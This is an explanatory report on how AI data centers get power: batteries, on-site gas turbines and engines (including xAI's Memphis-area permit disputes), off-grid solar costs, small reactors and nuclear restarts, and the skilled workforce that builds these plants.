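A battery can handle the swings in demand so that the generators don't have to. Suppose demand alternates between 100 MW and 50 MW every half second. The battery supplies 25 MW while demand is high and absorbs 25 MW while it is low, so the generators deliver a steady 75 MW. It has to deliver a lot of power but store little energy, because it charges or discharges only 3.5 kilowatt-hours each half second, less than a home battery holds.

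Starting or stopping a job takes much more storage. If a 100 MW job stops suddenly and the generators need ten minutes to ramp down, the battery has to absorb about 8 MWh. For that reason, Choukse and colleagues recommend combining batteries in the racks with controls on the chips that can ramp their power up and down gradually. The chips could smooth the swings without batteries by doing useless work during the pauses, but in a simulation, keeping them at or above 90% of full power used 10.5% more energy.

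*EasyRider* describes a rack with its own battery system that spreads millisecond jumps in power demand over 30 seconds or more. Large batteries serving a whole site are harder to run, and *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) calls their control an open challenge. Developers are still buying them. Liberty Energy, which builds on-site plants, said in July that its data-center clients' batteries averaged half the power capacity of their gas generators.

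### xAI's plants around Memphis

xAI (now SpaceXAI) has taken the route furthest in public view. It started its first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, in June 2024 with as many as 35 gas turbines, according to IBTimes Australia's *xAI's Memphis Data Center Sparks Outrage Over Unpermitted Gas Turbines*. The chips' demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which wore the turbine shafts, so the company installed 150 MW of Tesla's large batteries. The turbines had no air permits. After the civil-rights organization NAACP gave notice in June 2025 that it would sue, xAI removed 20 of them and obtained permits for the other 15.

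For Colossus 2, an xAI affiliate bought an old power-plant site in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, in July 2025. Mississippi let turbines on trailers run for up to 12 months without an air permit. According to the NAACP's lawsuit, as summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, xAI installed turbines there between August 1 and December 18, 2025, and had at least 27 by April 2026, totaling 495 MW. If xAI installed all 27 between August and December, it added more than 100 MW a month. In March 2026 the state approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines. By July, 59 unpermitted turbines were also running.

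An ordinary permit could have taken a year or more. The 495 MW could supply about 380 MW of servers, which would lose roughly $3.8 billion in value if they sat idle for a year. A company therefore has a strong reason to install the equipment before resolving any dispute over permits.

The permit dispute is over whether a turbine on a trailer counts as a temporary, mobile machine or as a power plant. The NAACP estimates that the 27 turbines could emit 1,700 tons of NOx a year. Federal law requires a full review, with modeling and public comment, for a simple-cycle plant that could emit at least 250 tons a year. The Justice Department asked the court to end the case, partly on national-security grounds, but Judge Debra Brown refused on October 19, 2026, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reported. On October 30 she denied xAI's request to dismiss the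 case and held that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's air rules. She had not yet decided whether to order the turbines shut off.

If she rules against xAI, other developers will find it harder to run turbines while they wait for permits. Portable reciprocating engines that stay at a site for less than 12 months would keep their own federal exemption.

### OpenAI's engines in Shackelford County

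The campus that Oracle is building for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, is a later and larger example. It will have no grid connection, and over 500 Jenbacher engines of 4.25 MW each will power 1.4 GW of computing hardware. The site looked far behind schedule in satellite images from April, but in September Holbrook and colleagues expected it to start operating imminently.

The engines add up to more than 2.1 GW. With cooling and losses, the site should draw 1.7 to 2 GW, so the builders have allowed 8 to 26% extra capacity, a range that includes the 18% from the engine calculation. This plant uses smaller and more efficient machines than Southaven, and its owners planned it as the main supply from the beginning. It also depends entirely on its engines and its gas, so a pipeline fault could stop more than a gigawatt of computers.

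### Air permits and gas pipelines

At 0.10 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour, a plant running all year reaches the 250-ton threshold at about 259 MW, so almost any gigawatt site that burns gas faces a full review. Oracle's New Mexico campus, Project Jupiter, tried to avoid that review by splitting its turbines into two plants, each with an emissions cap just under the threshold. After 7,155 public comments, the applicant withdrew that plan in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, cutting expected NOx by about 92%. The state's supreme court paused the new permit case in August.

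Fuel cells respond slowly to sudden changes in load, so they need supercapacitors, which store a little energy and release it very fast. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that Jupiter's 2.45 GW would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, while the largest existing installation is 58 MW.

Gas supply can delay a site even when the generating equipment is ready. Generating 1 GW at about 40% efficiency takes roughly 200 million cubic feet of gas a day. In Texas, a pipeline developer needs little more than the state regulator's approval and agreements with landowners, and one company budgeted $120 million for a 31-mile extension. A federally regulated pipeline takes longer. A 13-mile branch in Louisiana will take 19 months from application to service, even though it needs no compressor stations.

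Jupiter's pipeline was due on August 15, 2026, but on that date it still had no approved route. Its builder has since moved the date to February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expect first gas in April or May and full supply in mid-2028. Their forecast is more optimistic than SemiAnalysis's earlier one, which put first power in 2029.

### How much these machines could add by 2030

The 75 GW of firm orders could supply about 49 GW of computing hardware, assuming the engine site's 18% of spare capacity and a further 1.3-fold allowance for cooling and losses. To reach 49 GW by the end of 2030, the computing hardware running on on-site power would have to double every year from 3 GW. Holbrook and colleagues predict several years of at least doubling, but their forecast leaves little room for delays in permits or pipelines. The orders also include large turbines and some speculative purchases.

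Engine factories can expand faster than turbine factories. INNIO, which makes Jenbacher engines, plans to nearly triple its output in five years, and Caterpillar plans to raise large-engine output to almost three times the 2024 level. Aeroderivative turbines are less promising because they need the same scarce blade castings as large turbines. Every on-site plant also adds to demand for switchgear.

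The gas supply is less of a limit. Running all 49 GW at full load would burn about 13 billion cubic feet a day, a little over a tenth of American production. Getting the gas to the right places is harder.

### When the grid connection arrives

Many developers describe on-site plants as bridge power, a temporary supply until the grid connection is ready. Latitude Media's *Is the gas turbine bottleneck solving itself* reports that the bank Jefferies estimates this period could last up to ten years. An engine can run 40,000 to 80,000 hours before its first major overhaul, and 80,000 hours is more than 11 years at 80% use. Jefferies still expects most sites to move eventually to the grid, which is cheaper and more reliable.

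Many plants will probably stay on as backup after that. In Texas, a paid-off engine plant is an easy way to qualify for the extra grid power available under Batch Zero to sites with their own generation. The plant's air permit would have to let it run when the grid is strained.

Other owners will sell their machines or move them to the next site. If the 75 GW now on order provided bridge power for five years on average and half of it was then sold or moved, second-hand machines would supply about 7 GW a year in the 2030s. Later developers would wait less time for equipment, but the engine makers now expanding would have to compete with their own used machines.

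## Solar panels and batteries without the grid

Unlike engines and small turbines, solar panels need no gas pipeline, and the world's factories can already make far more of them than customers install. In December 2024, five people from the payments company Stripe and two energy firms argued that AI companies could run new data centers mostly on panels and batteries, with no grid connection. Hardly anyone has tried this, and no one has done it at the scale of a leading AI site. The requirements of a site that size explain most of the reluctance.

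### Sizing a supply for 1 GW

A 1 GW data center uses 24 GWh a day. In West Texas, panels that turn to follow the sun have a capacity factor of about 25%, so each gigawatt of them produces about 6 GWh a day. The panels can power the data center directly for about ten hours. The other 14 GWh has to come from batteries, which return about 90% of the energy they take in, so the panels must produce 10 + 14 ÷ 0.9, or 25.6 GWh. That takes 4.3 GW of panels on an average day.

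On a typical December day, each gigawatt of panels yields about 4.2 GWh, so the site needs about 6.1 GW of them. In June, around 40% of the same panels' output would go to waste because the site couldn't use it. In *How to Make Off Grid Data Centers Affordable*, the energy writer Vernon similarly estimated that a site whose generators supply 1% of its energy needs 6.1 GW of panels per gigawatt of load in El Paso and 5.3 GW in Yuma, Arizona.

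The batteries have to last through a December night of 15 to 16 hours, which takes about 17 GWh of storage. Cloudy weeks require much more. If the panels made 30% of their normal December output for five days, the site would fall short by about 16 GWh a day, or 80 GWh over the five days. At $200 per kilowatt-hour, batteries to cover that shortfall would cost $16 billion, and the site would drain them fully only a few times a year.

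Most designs keep gas generators for bad weather. After several cloudy days the batteries may be empty at midnight, so the generators have to be able to carry the whole load. Including spares, that takes about 1.25 GW of generators, as much as a site with no panels would need.

*AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (Reinhardt, 2025) describes how much land off-grid solar needs. A 500 MW site in the December 2024 study has a 19.7-square-mile solar farm with roughly 5 million panels. Doubling the area for 1 GW gives 39 square miles, 1.7 times the land area of Manhattan. The batteries and generators would fit on a third of a square mile.

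### The December 2024 study

The study *Fast, scalable, clean, and cheap enough* used an hourly simulation, which two of its researchers described to Heatmap, an energy news site. For a given place, the model estimates solar output in every hour of the year, charges the batteries with any surplus, discharges them when the panels fall short, and runs the generators for the rest. The team tried many combinations in 50 MW steps to find the cheapest way to reach each solar share.

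The estimated cost of power was $86 per megawatt-hour for a site with only gas turbines, $93 with 44% solar and $109 with 90% solar. Costs rose steeply beyond that, because the last few percent require panels and batteries for rare cloudy spells. Co-author Zeke Hausfather expected the design to have power more than 99% of the time. He thought that was enough for training, though it is well short of the 99.999% that operators of data centers serving customers have traditionally wanted.

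Paces, a firm that makes software for finding energy sites, searched the Southwest for suitable land and found room for 1,200 GW of data centers, mostly in West Texas. At 39 square miles per gigawatt, they would cover about 47,000 square miles, roughly the land area of New York State. The country therefore has enough land, but a developer still has to assemble a 39-square-mile site from willing owners. About 95% of the land is private, so developers there wouldn't need the federal permits that public land requires. All the sites lie near gas pipelines for backup power. The team wrote that a developer using diesel backup instead could build almost anywhere with good sun, according to pv magazine's *Off-grid solar-plus-storage could power data centers used for training AI models* (2024).

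One estimate is about two years to operation, which Epoch AI quotes as one to two years for land and permits, then one to two years of construction. The stages total two to four years, so two years is the fast end unless they overlap. *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*, by the same authors in North American Clean Energy, gives 12 to 18 months for a well-planned project with streamlined approvals. Nobody has yet built a site large enough to test either figure.

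### Costs at 2026 prices

The table below gives rough estimates for a 1 GW load in West Texas. *Minimizing Grid Interconnection Capacity Requirements for AI Data Centers* (2026) gives the higher prices of $1.43 million per megawatt of panels and $477 per kilowatt-hour of batteries, based on a US national laboratory's projections for 2026. A large buyer might get the lower prices of $1 million and $200. Every design includes 1.25 GW of gas engines at $1,800 per kilowatt, running at 42% efficiency on gas costing $4 per million British thermal units. The owner pays 12% of the purchase price each year to cover a 20-year loan at 8% interest, maintenance and some replacement.

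| Solar share | Panels | Batteries | Cost per MWh, higher prices | Cost per MWh, lower prices | December 2024 study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | None | $63 | $63 | $86 |
| About 45% | 2 GW | 2 GWh | $101 | $82 | $93 |
| About 70% | 3.5 GW | 8 GWh | $161 | $110 | No figure |
| About 90% | 5 GW | 15 GWh | $230 | $144 | $109 |

Solar compares much worse with gas here than in the study, where the 90% solar site cost only $23 more than gas. Assumptions about gas prices and taxes can explain most of the difference. With gas at $7 and the 30% federal tax credit that solar farms and batteries could claim in 2024, the costs in the lower-price column would be $88 for gas alone and $113 for 90% solar.

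A 2025 law ended the tax credit for solar farms that start construction after July 4, 2026, unless they are running by the end of 2027. Batteries still qualify, but with limits on Chinese parts. The import duty on Chinese storage batteries also rose from 7.5% to 25% in January 2026. If the imported equipment costs $120 per kilowatt-hour before duty, a 25% duty adds about $450 million to a 90% solar site, or $6 per megawatt-hour. Losing the tax credit on panels and batteries would cost more than five times as much as the duty.

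Panels don't pay for themselves at a gas-powered site in Texas either. Without batteries, their power costs about $55 to $78 per megawatt-hour, and each megawatt-hour saves $33 of fuel. Gas would have to cost roughly $7 to $10 per million BTU before a developer who already owned the engines saved money by adding panels.

An AI company might still pay the premium to open sooner. At the prices in the table, a 90% solar site costs $0.7 to $1.5 billion a year more than a gas site. The site's computing hardware, worth about $23 billion, loses around $640 million in value for each idle month. Over the hardware's three-year life, the premium equals the value lost in about three to seven idle months, so solar is worth it if it gets the site running earlier than gas would by more than that. But the 90% design has to wait for the same generators as the gas site.

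### Leaving out the gas

A site with no generators avoids that wait. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) models sites with 100,000 AI chips and a design load of about 131 MW at more than 4,000 locations across the United States. Its solar sites use no gas and meet the full load in 99% of hours. In West Texas their power costs $330 per megawatt-hour with alternating current and $270 with direct current from the panels to the racks. Direct current costs less because less power is lost in conversion and the site doesn't need inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current. According to the paper, some of the safety equipment for a direct-current system is not yet on the market.

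Costs depended much more on sunlight during the worst five days than on the yearly average. A site in Colorado and a foggy one in northern California received about the same sunlight over the year, but power cost $210 at the Colorado site and $610 at the California site.

Newkirk and colleagues then added the cost of waiting, valuing each hour that a chip sits idle at $2.40, the rental price of an Nvidia H100. In their model, solar sites take two years, gas turbine plants about four, and grid connections two and a half to five, depending on the state. With this cost included, direct-current solar was cheapest in 85% of locations, or about 55% if gas plants took three years.

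The same method shows how reliable a site should be. With cooling, an H100 draws about 1 kilowatt, so each missing kilowatt-hour loses $2.40 of computing. Raising reliability from 90% to 99% of hours is therefore worth about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, and it costs less than that in most climates. Going from 99% to 99.9% was not worth the cost anywhere. A site with 99% reliability is still short of power for 88 hours a year, much of it during long cloudy spells. A training run can save its progress and stop for three days, but a site serving users would have to send their requests to other sites.

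Two assumptions in the model by Newkirk and colleagues favor solar. The first is that each hour a chip waits for power costs its full rental price, as though every chip had already arrived and sat unused. That price includes profit, electricity and staff. Counting only the hardware's loss of value, the cost is closer to 90 cents an hour. In the model, solar beats the grid at the median location only if an hour is worth more than $1.61, though the threshold is below $1 in the sunniest places. A company racing its rivals might reasonably use the higher value. The second assumption, which matters more, is that all gas plants use turbines. Newkirk and colleagues left reciprocating engines, which take one to two years to arrive, for future work. Solar has no clear lead in speed over these engines.

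### Are there enough panels and batteries?

If developers built 10 GW of 90% solar sites a year, enough for 30 GW in three years, they would need 50 GW of panels and 150 GWh of batteries annually. The world totals below are rough, and the American battery figure assumes the 20 GW of batteries added each year can run for three hours at full output.

| | Needed each year | United States | World |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
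| Panels | 50 GW | 40 GW installed a year; factories can make 55 GW | About 600 GW installed; factories can make over 1,000 GW |
| Batteries | 150 GWh | About 60 GWh installed on the grid | Roughly 1,500 GWh made, mostly for vehicles |

World factories could easily supply the panels and batteries for a few dozen data centers. These would take about a tenth of the world's battery output and less than a tenth of its panel output, and panel makers, unlike gas turbine makers, have idle capacity now. In Binder's model, the high upfront cost of solar slows the growth of an economy that runs on it over longer periods, but that hardly affects so few data centers.

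The United States would have a harder time supplying these sites on its own. They would more than double its yearly panel installations and need two and a half times as many batteries as it now adds to the grid. American factories assemble enough panels, but mostly from imported cells. Argonne National Laboratory expects American battery-cell capacity to grow by around 930 GWh through 2030, according to Epoch AI, although carmakers will want most of it. Until then, many of the batteries would come from China. An import duty only raises their price, but a ban, or customs holding shipments, could delay a whole site.

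Used electric-car batteries could replace some imported ones. A pack that has lost a quarter of its capacity is poor for driving but still good for storage. If each retired pack held 50 kWh, a site that gets 90% of its energy from solar would need 300,000 of them, probably more than the country now retires in a year.

Installation would also take many workers. To mount 10 million panels in 18 months, crews would have to install about 18,000 a day. The job is repetitive and needs less training than high-voltage work, but a remote site has to house the workers.

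### What developers have built

The off-grid solar sites running today are small. In the desert near Tonopah, Nevada, a cryptocurrency company has been running computers on solar panels and batteries since February 2025, according to pv magazine's *Inside the massive private power grids fueling the U.S. data center boom* (2026). The supplier had installed 10 MWh of batteries by early 2026. Based on the supplier's standard unit, which pairs a 215 kWh battery cabinet with 56 kW of panels, that much storage would support a steady load of well under 1 MW.

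In Sparks, Nevada, the data-center developer Crusoe runs AI computers on solar panels and used electric-car batteries from Redwood Materials, a recycling company. The batteries held about 63 MWh when the system opened in 2025, enough to supply roughly 4 MW through a winter night. *Second-life EV batteries approved for data center microgrid expansion* (pv magazine, 2026) reports that the companies announced an expansion in March 2026. Crusoe has also ordered 12 GWh of iron-air batteries from Form Energy, which could supply 120 MW for about four days. Iron-air batteries charge and discharge slowly but use cheap materials, so they suit cloudy spells.

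Larger projects use solar as a supplement. GW Ranch in Texas has permits for 7.65 GW of generation, mostly gas, and up to 750 MW of solar. At a 25% capacity factor, those panels would average under 190 MW. OpenAI chose SB Energy, a solar developer, to build a 1.2 GW data center in Milam County, Texas, with new solar farms and batteries. pv magazine's *SB Energy secures $1 billion from OpenAI and SoftBank* (2026) lists grid modernization among the project's aims, so the site probably won't be off-grid. Google has contracted for 1.6 GW of solar and 1.9 GWh of batteries in Arkansas but will get the power through the utility, according to Investing News Network's *AI Power Crunch Spurs Off-Grid Battery Boom* (2026).

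### Why the largest sites still choose gas

Even in the Texas Panhandle, one of the sunnier parts of the country, Google is installing 930 MW of off-grid aeroderivative gas turbines for its Armstrong County campus, SemiAnalysis reports. Gas is cheap in Texas, and engines and small turbines are available within a year or two, so panels add cost without saving much time. Developers also want 99.999% uptime, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *AI Boom Strains US Power Network, Driving Data Centers Off Grid* (2026), and they expect to get closer to it with gas. They still buy many batteries, but use them to smooth the output of gas plants.

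Lenders are also cautious because there is no working example. Reinhardt puts the cost of a 500 MW site, including the data center, at $25 to $30 billion, too much to spend on a test. Large solar farms in California, Texas and Australia have had trouble with very fast electrical disturbances, and an off-grid site would have no wider grid to help absorb them. Reinhardt proposes running sites of 1, 10 and then 100 MW for several months each, first normally and then with deliberate faults. If the two trials at each size took four months apiece, all six would take two years before anyone started on a gigawatt site.

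Solar would be more attractive if gas generation became harder to build, either because engine makers sold out as turbine makers have or because a court stopped developers from running turbines before they have permits. By the engine figures used earlier, a 90% solar site would emit about 100 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, so with a binding limit on its generators' running hours it could stay under the 250-ton threshold for a full federal review. Better storage could also make solar cheaper. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* (2025), a preprint, estimates that a 1 GW solar site could save $1.1 billion a year by storing some of its energy as hydrogen instead of relying on batteries alone. Hydrogen could carry some of the summer surplus into winter, but it would need electrolyzers, storage and fuel cells on a scale that no data center has yet tried.

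## Small reactors and restarted nuclear plants

Nuclear reactors can run through cloudy weeks, need no gas pipeline, and use a tiny fraction of the land that a solar farm needs. AI companies have signed contracts for several gigawatts of small reactors, but no American company has yet put one into commercial service. Nearly all the nuclear power added in the United States before 2031 will come from reopening closed plants and upgrading running ones.

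### What factory production would change

A nuclear reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in a chain reaction. Most American reactors supply around 1,000 MW, and crews built them largely on site. Small modular reactors supply up to about 300 MW, and their makers plan to build most of each one in a factory and ship it in sections. Microreactors, which supply up to about 20 MW, could arrive almost fully assembled.

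Factory work can overlap with site work. If the foundations take two years and the reactor takes another two, doing both at once saves up to two years. Workers who make the same part repeatedly should also get faster and make fewer mistakes.

The disadvantage of small reactors is their higher cost per kilowatt. By a common engineering rule, a plant's cost rises with the 0.6 power of its size, so a 300 MW reactor costs about 1.7 times as much per kilowatt as an 1,100 MW one, and a 75 MW reactor 2.9 times as much. If costs fell 15% with every doubling of the number built, the 300 MW design would match the large reactor's cost per kilowatt after about nine units, and the 75 MW design after about 100. That rate of decline is optimistic, because American reactors became more expensive as companies built more of them in the 1970s and 1980s.

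### Contracts and construction sites

Google agreed in 2024 to buy up to 500 MW from Kairos Power by 2035, according to Inc. Russia. Amazon has the right to buy 320 MW, and possibly 960 MW, from X-energy reactors at the planned Cascade plant in Washington State, according to Voltgrid News' *Energy Northwest Cascade SMR* (2026). In January 2026 Meta agreed to support as many as eight TerraPower reactors, totaling about 2.8 GW, and a 1.2 GW group of Oklo reactors in Ohio. Together these deals cover up to about 5.5 GW, and builders have broken ground on 50 MW of it, at Kairos's Hermes 2 in Tennessee.

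The table includes projects for other customers because data-center orders would use the same designs. American reactors need a construction permit and usually a separate operating license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

| Project | Power | License | Construction | Promised start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oklo Aurora, Idaho | 75 MW | Energy Department authorization first, commercial license later | Ground broken September 2025 | Late 2027 or early 2028, by its 2025 plan |
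| Kairos Hermes 2, Tennessee | 50 MW | Construction permit, November 2024 | Ground broken April 2026 | 2030 |
| GE Vernova Hitachi BWRX-300, Darlington, Ontario | 300 MW | Canadian construction license, April 2025 | Under way since 2025 | End of 2030 |
| TerraPower Natrium, Kemmerer, Wyoming | 345 MW | Construction permit, March 2026 | Excavation and early foundation work | 2031 |
| BWRX-300, Clinch River, Tennessee | 300 MW | Construction permit, 2026 | The permit allows it to begin | Early 2030s |
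| X-energy Long Mott, Texas | 320 MW | Construction permit, November 2026 | None | Early 2030s |
| X-energy Cascade, Washington | 320–960 MW | No application | None | 2030s |

A construction permit doesn't commit anyone to build. Dow, the chemical company that would own Long Mott, still needs more design work and its board's approval, and expects to consider only a preliminary investment decision in 2027, according to Chemical Processing's *Dow's Texas Nuclear Project Receives NRC Construction Permit*.

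TerraPower has gone further, but its main contractor, Bechtel, left in September 2026 after the two failed to agree on terms for the next phase. TerraPower said the schedule would hold, according to World Nuclear News' *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project* (2026). Two months later, the company had not named a replacement, and plans to house hundreds of construction workers were unresolved, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Kemmerer Faces Worker Housing Crunch Amid Questions Over TerraPower Contractor* (2026).

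### The Energy Department's July 2026 target

A 2025 executive order directed the Department of Energy to authorize at least three advanced reactors, with the goal that by July 4, 2026, each would reach criticality, the point at which its chain reaction sustains itself. The department reviewed the reactors' safety itself instead of requiring an NRC license.

Four reactors reached criticality by the July 4 deadline, according to POWER's *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL*: Antares on June 4, Valar on June 18, Deployable Energy on June 30 and Aalo on July 4. All but Deployable's came from the pilot program, for which the department had originally chosen 11 projects, including Oklo's. Deployable's came through a different federal program.

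All four reached criticality at essentially zero power, so they tested the physics of the core but produced no useful heat. Valar had hoped to be making power by July 4 but missed that date. POWER's *Valar Atomic’s Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* reports that the reactor's first power level is 100 kilowatts of heat. That would make perhaps 35 kilowatts of electricity, about a third of what one rack of Nvidia's AI chips draws.

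The construction speed is more impressive. Aalo went from breaking ground to criticality in eight months, and Valar in about nine. Aalo's test reactor uses the same full-size core parts as its planned 10 MW commercial model. But Aalo still has to show that the cooling, turbine and fuel work together at full power, and it needs an NRC license before it can supply a commercial data center.

### Reopening closed plants

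Three American owners are restarting reactors that they or previous owners shut down because the electricity was too expensive. Together the plants would supply 2.25 GW, and federal loans could reach $4.4 billion, according to WHYY's *U.S. reviving shuttered nuclear plants as electricity demand grows*.

| Plant | Power | Closed | Promised restart | Buyer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Palisades, Michigan | 805 MW | 2022 | First fall 2025, now contracted for March 2027 | Two rural cooperatives |
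| Crane, Pennsylvania (formerly Three Mile Island 1) | 835 MW | 2019 | First 2028, now 2027 | Microsoft |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | 615 MW | 2020 | 2029 | Google |

Palisades is furthest along and has had the most trouble. Its owner, Holtec, bought it to dismantle it and had never run a reactor. Inspectors found cracks in about 1,400 tubes in the steam generators, where the reactor's hot water boils a separate supply of water for the turbine. In September 2026 a fuel assembly tipped 30 degrees after workers placed it in the core, and retrieving it took until late October, according to Michigan Public's *Fuel loading to resume at Palisades after workers remove damaged fuel assembly* (2026). The NRC also found that staff in two departments hesitated to raise safety concerns for fear of retaliation, though it identified no violations.

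By November 30, workers at Palisades had loaded all 204 fuel assemblies and closed the reactor vessel, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). They still have to finish testing the safety systems, heat and pressurize the coolant, start the chain reaction and connect the generator. Holtec has not publicly committed to a restart date. A March restart is possible, but another repair like the last one would probably delay it.

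Crane's restart is ahead of its original schedule. Its reactor ran until 2019, unlike the other reactor on the site, which partly melted down in 1979. The grid connection was an obstacle because the plant had been closed too long to keep its right to deliver capacity in PJM. In June 2026 FERC let the owner, Constellation, transfer 760 MW of rights from a plant in Philadelphia. As of late September, the NRC still had to rule on one exemption and three license changes, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026).

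The Crane project will cost about $1.6 billion, or $1,900 per kilowatt, compared with roughly $16,000 per kilowatt for the two new Vogtle reactors. But companies have dismantled most other closed American reactors, so few more restarts are possible.

Upgrades are a larger source of new capacity. Owners can install better turbines and steam generators and then run the reactor at higher power. The Vanguard USA's *Google backs 890 MW nuclear uprates, DOE offers Vistra $4.2B* reports that Google's agreement with Constellation covers 890 MW of upgrades at 11 reactors for $4.3 billion, about $4,800 per kilowatt. The first upgrade should come by 2028 and the last before the end of 2032. Google also agreed to buy 2,700 MW from Constellation's existing plants, which adds no capacity.

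### Fuel, forgings and permits

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the type that splits easily. Ordinary reactors use fuel enriched to 3–5% uranium-235. The Kairos, TerraPower, X-energy and Oklo designs use HALEU, which is enriched to between 5% and 20%, and most need more than 10%. The BWRX-300 uses ordinary fuel.

In 2022 TerraPower delayed its Kemmerer reactor by at least two years because the only commercial supplier of its fuel, HALEU, was Russian. Centrus, an American company, was making about 0.9 tonnes a year in 2025. If a reactor gets 160 gigawatt-days of heat from each tonne and turns 40% of it into electricity, a gigawatt of capacity running 90% of the time needs about 5 tonnes a year. Kemmerer would need about 1.8 tonnes a year, twice Centrus's output, and its first core would take several years' worth of fuel at once.

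Other enrichment plants are coming, but not all would help. Voltgrid News' *Orano's Project IKE* (2026) describes a large plant in Tennessee that could supply ordinary fuel for nearly 30 big reactors. Its design enriches uranium only to 10%, and the NRC has moved its target for finishing the review from April to June 2027. Ordinary fuel is tight too, since Russia supplied nearly 26% of the enriched uranium for American reactors in 2025, according to WMUK's *Holtec begins refueling Palisades' nuclear reactor* (2026).

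The supply of large steel forgings limits some reactor designs more than others. A reactor cooled by pressurized water needs a thick steel vessel, forged from a huge ingot on a press that only a few companies own. Smaller reactors need smaller forgings, which more companies can make, though the BWRX-300 still needs a heavy vessel. Kairos and TerraPower can use much thinner vessels because their coolants, molten salt and liquid sodium, stay liquid near atmospheric pressure.

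Licensing has become a smaller part of the wait. Vogtle's owners waited four years for their license, from 2008 to 2012. TerraPower's construction permit took two years, and Dow's took about 20 months. Both projects still need operating licenses, but the NRC can review those applications during construction.

### Promised and actual building times

Building times are a larger problem. The figures below are rounded and cover the time from the start of construction to first power on the grid. The planned times are those that builders gave near the start.

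| Reactor | Type | Planned | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fuqing 5, China | Large, first of its design | 5 years | 5.5 years |
| Barakah 1, United Arab Emirates | Large | 5 years | 8 years |
| Shidao Bay, China | Small, gas-cooled | 5 years | 9 years |
| Vogtle 3, United States | Large | 4 years | 10 years |
| Akademik Lomonosov, Russia | Two small reactors on a barge | 3 years | 13 years |
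| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | Large, first of its design | 4 years | 17 years |
| Flamanville 3, France | Large | 5 years | 17 years |

The median project in the table took 2.5 times as long as planned. The table leaves out many Chinese and South Korean reactors that finished close to schedule, so it overstates the usual delay for a repeated design. But most of the American small reactors are first of their kind, and the two small projects in the table were about as late as the large ones. Shidao Bay uses fuel pebbles and helium cooling, as X-energy's design does.

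Kairos plans for Hermes 2 to take four years, but with the median delay it would start in 2036. Kairos is trying to reduce the risk of delay by building test versions first. Its first nuclear reactor, Hermes 1, will make no electricity, and in September the company was still testing precast concrete shielding for Hermes 2 in a mockup, according to World Nuclear News' *Kairos completes first phase of testing in ETU 3 reactor mockup* (2026). Samsung C&T, which helped build Barakah, has also joined the project.

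### How much could run by 2030 and 2035

These are rough estimates of added American capacity at the end of each year.

| Source | Promised for 2030 | Plausible in 2030 | Plausible in 2035 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restarts | 2.25 GW | 1.6–2.25 GW | 2.25 GW |
| Upgrades | 5 GW, a federal goal | 0.3–1 GW | 1.5–4 GW |
| Small reactors | About 0.1 GW | 0–0.1 GW | 0–2.5 GW |
| New large reactors | None | None | 0–2.2 GW |
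| Total | About 7 GW | 2–3 GW | 4–11 GW |

The low restart figure for 2030 assumes that Duane Arnold is late. Upgrades will fall far short of the federal goal unless owners announce many more soon. The Google, Amazon and Meta deals and Vistra's plans add up to only about 1.5 GW, and Vistra doesn't plan to file its applications until 2029 to 2032. The high figure for small reactors in 2035 would require nearly every American project in the first table, plus Holtec's two planned reactors beside Palisades.

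The Trump administration plans to lend $17.5 billion toward ten new large reactors (Patteson 2026, *Nuclear developers hit Trump’s July 4 deadline*). If they took as long to build as the Vogtle reactors, none would run before the late 2030s. The 2.2 GW in the table would come from two half-built reactors in South Carolina that a new owner hopes to finish.

Even 3 GW in 2030 would be less than 3% of the 110 GW that Wood Mackenzie expects American data centers to reach that year.

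### What a takeoff would speed up

Licensing documents are probably the easiest part to speed up with AI, and Constellation already plans to use Google's tools for some of that work. But permits for the leading projects now take two years or less, so halving that time would save at most a year.

Enrichment could grow quickly once robots can build factories. An enrichment plant contains thousands of identical centrifuges, and adding more raises output in proportion. Governments would still restrict who could build these plants, because enriching uranium to 20% takes about nine tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Robots could also weld reactor vessels and pour concrete around the clock, and better planning would prevent some rework of the kind that delayed Vogtle.

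Testing would be harder to shorten. New fuel has to spend years in a reactor to show how it ages, and the Energy Department's first modern test of the coated fuel particles that X-energy and Kairos use took about three years. If a factory made one 10 MW reactor a day (3.65 GW a year) and a flaw appeared only after two years of running, the factory would already have shipped about 730 reactors with the same flaw. A builder could accept that risk or wait to see how the first units run, but regulators would probably require some waiting.

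Binder's estimate that an all-nuclear economy could double in 1.4 years leaves out construction time. He counts the effective delay as half the building time, so a reactor that takes five years to build has a delay of two and a half years, longer than the doubling time. Nuclear power would therefore add little to the first doubling of energy output unless robots could build full-power reactors about as fast as Aalo built its test reactor.

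## Electricians and other skilled workers

People have to build power plants until robots can, and the largest sites need thousands of workers at once. AI companies can pay these workers more than almost any other employer. But training an electrician takes four to five years, so in the short run the companies mostly hire people away from other work.

### The trades and the peak workforce

Electricians do much of the skilled work inside a data center. They mount trays and conduit (pipe that protects wires), pull cable through them, and connect it to switchgear, batteries and racks. Pipefitters and welders build the cooling loops and, at a gas plant, the steam and fuel lines. Boilermakers assemble the plant's boilers, which recover exhaust heat. Line workers build the transmission line, and high-voltage technicians test the transformers and breakers before the utility switches on the substation.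 Transformer winders work in factories, often hundreds of miles away.

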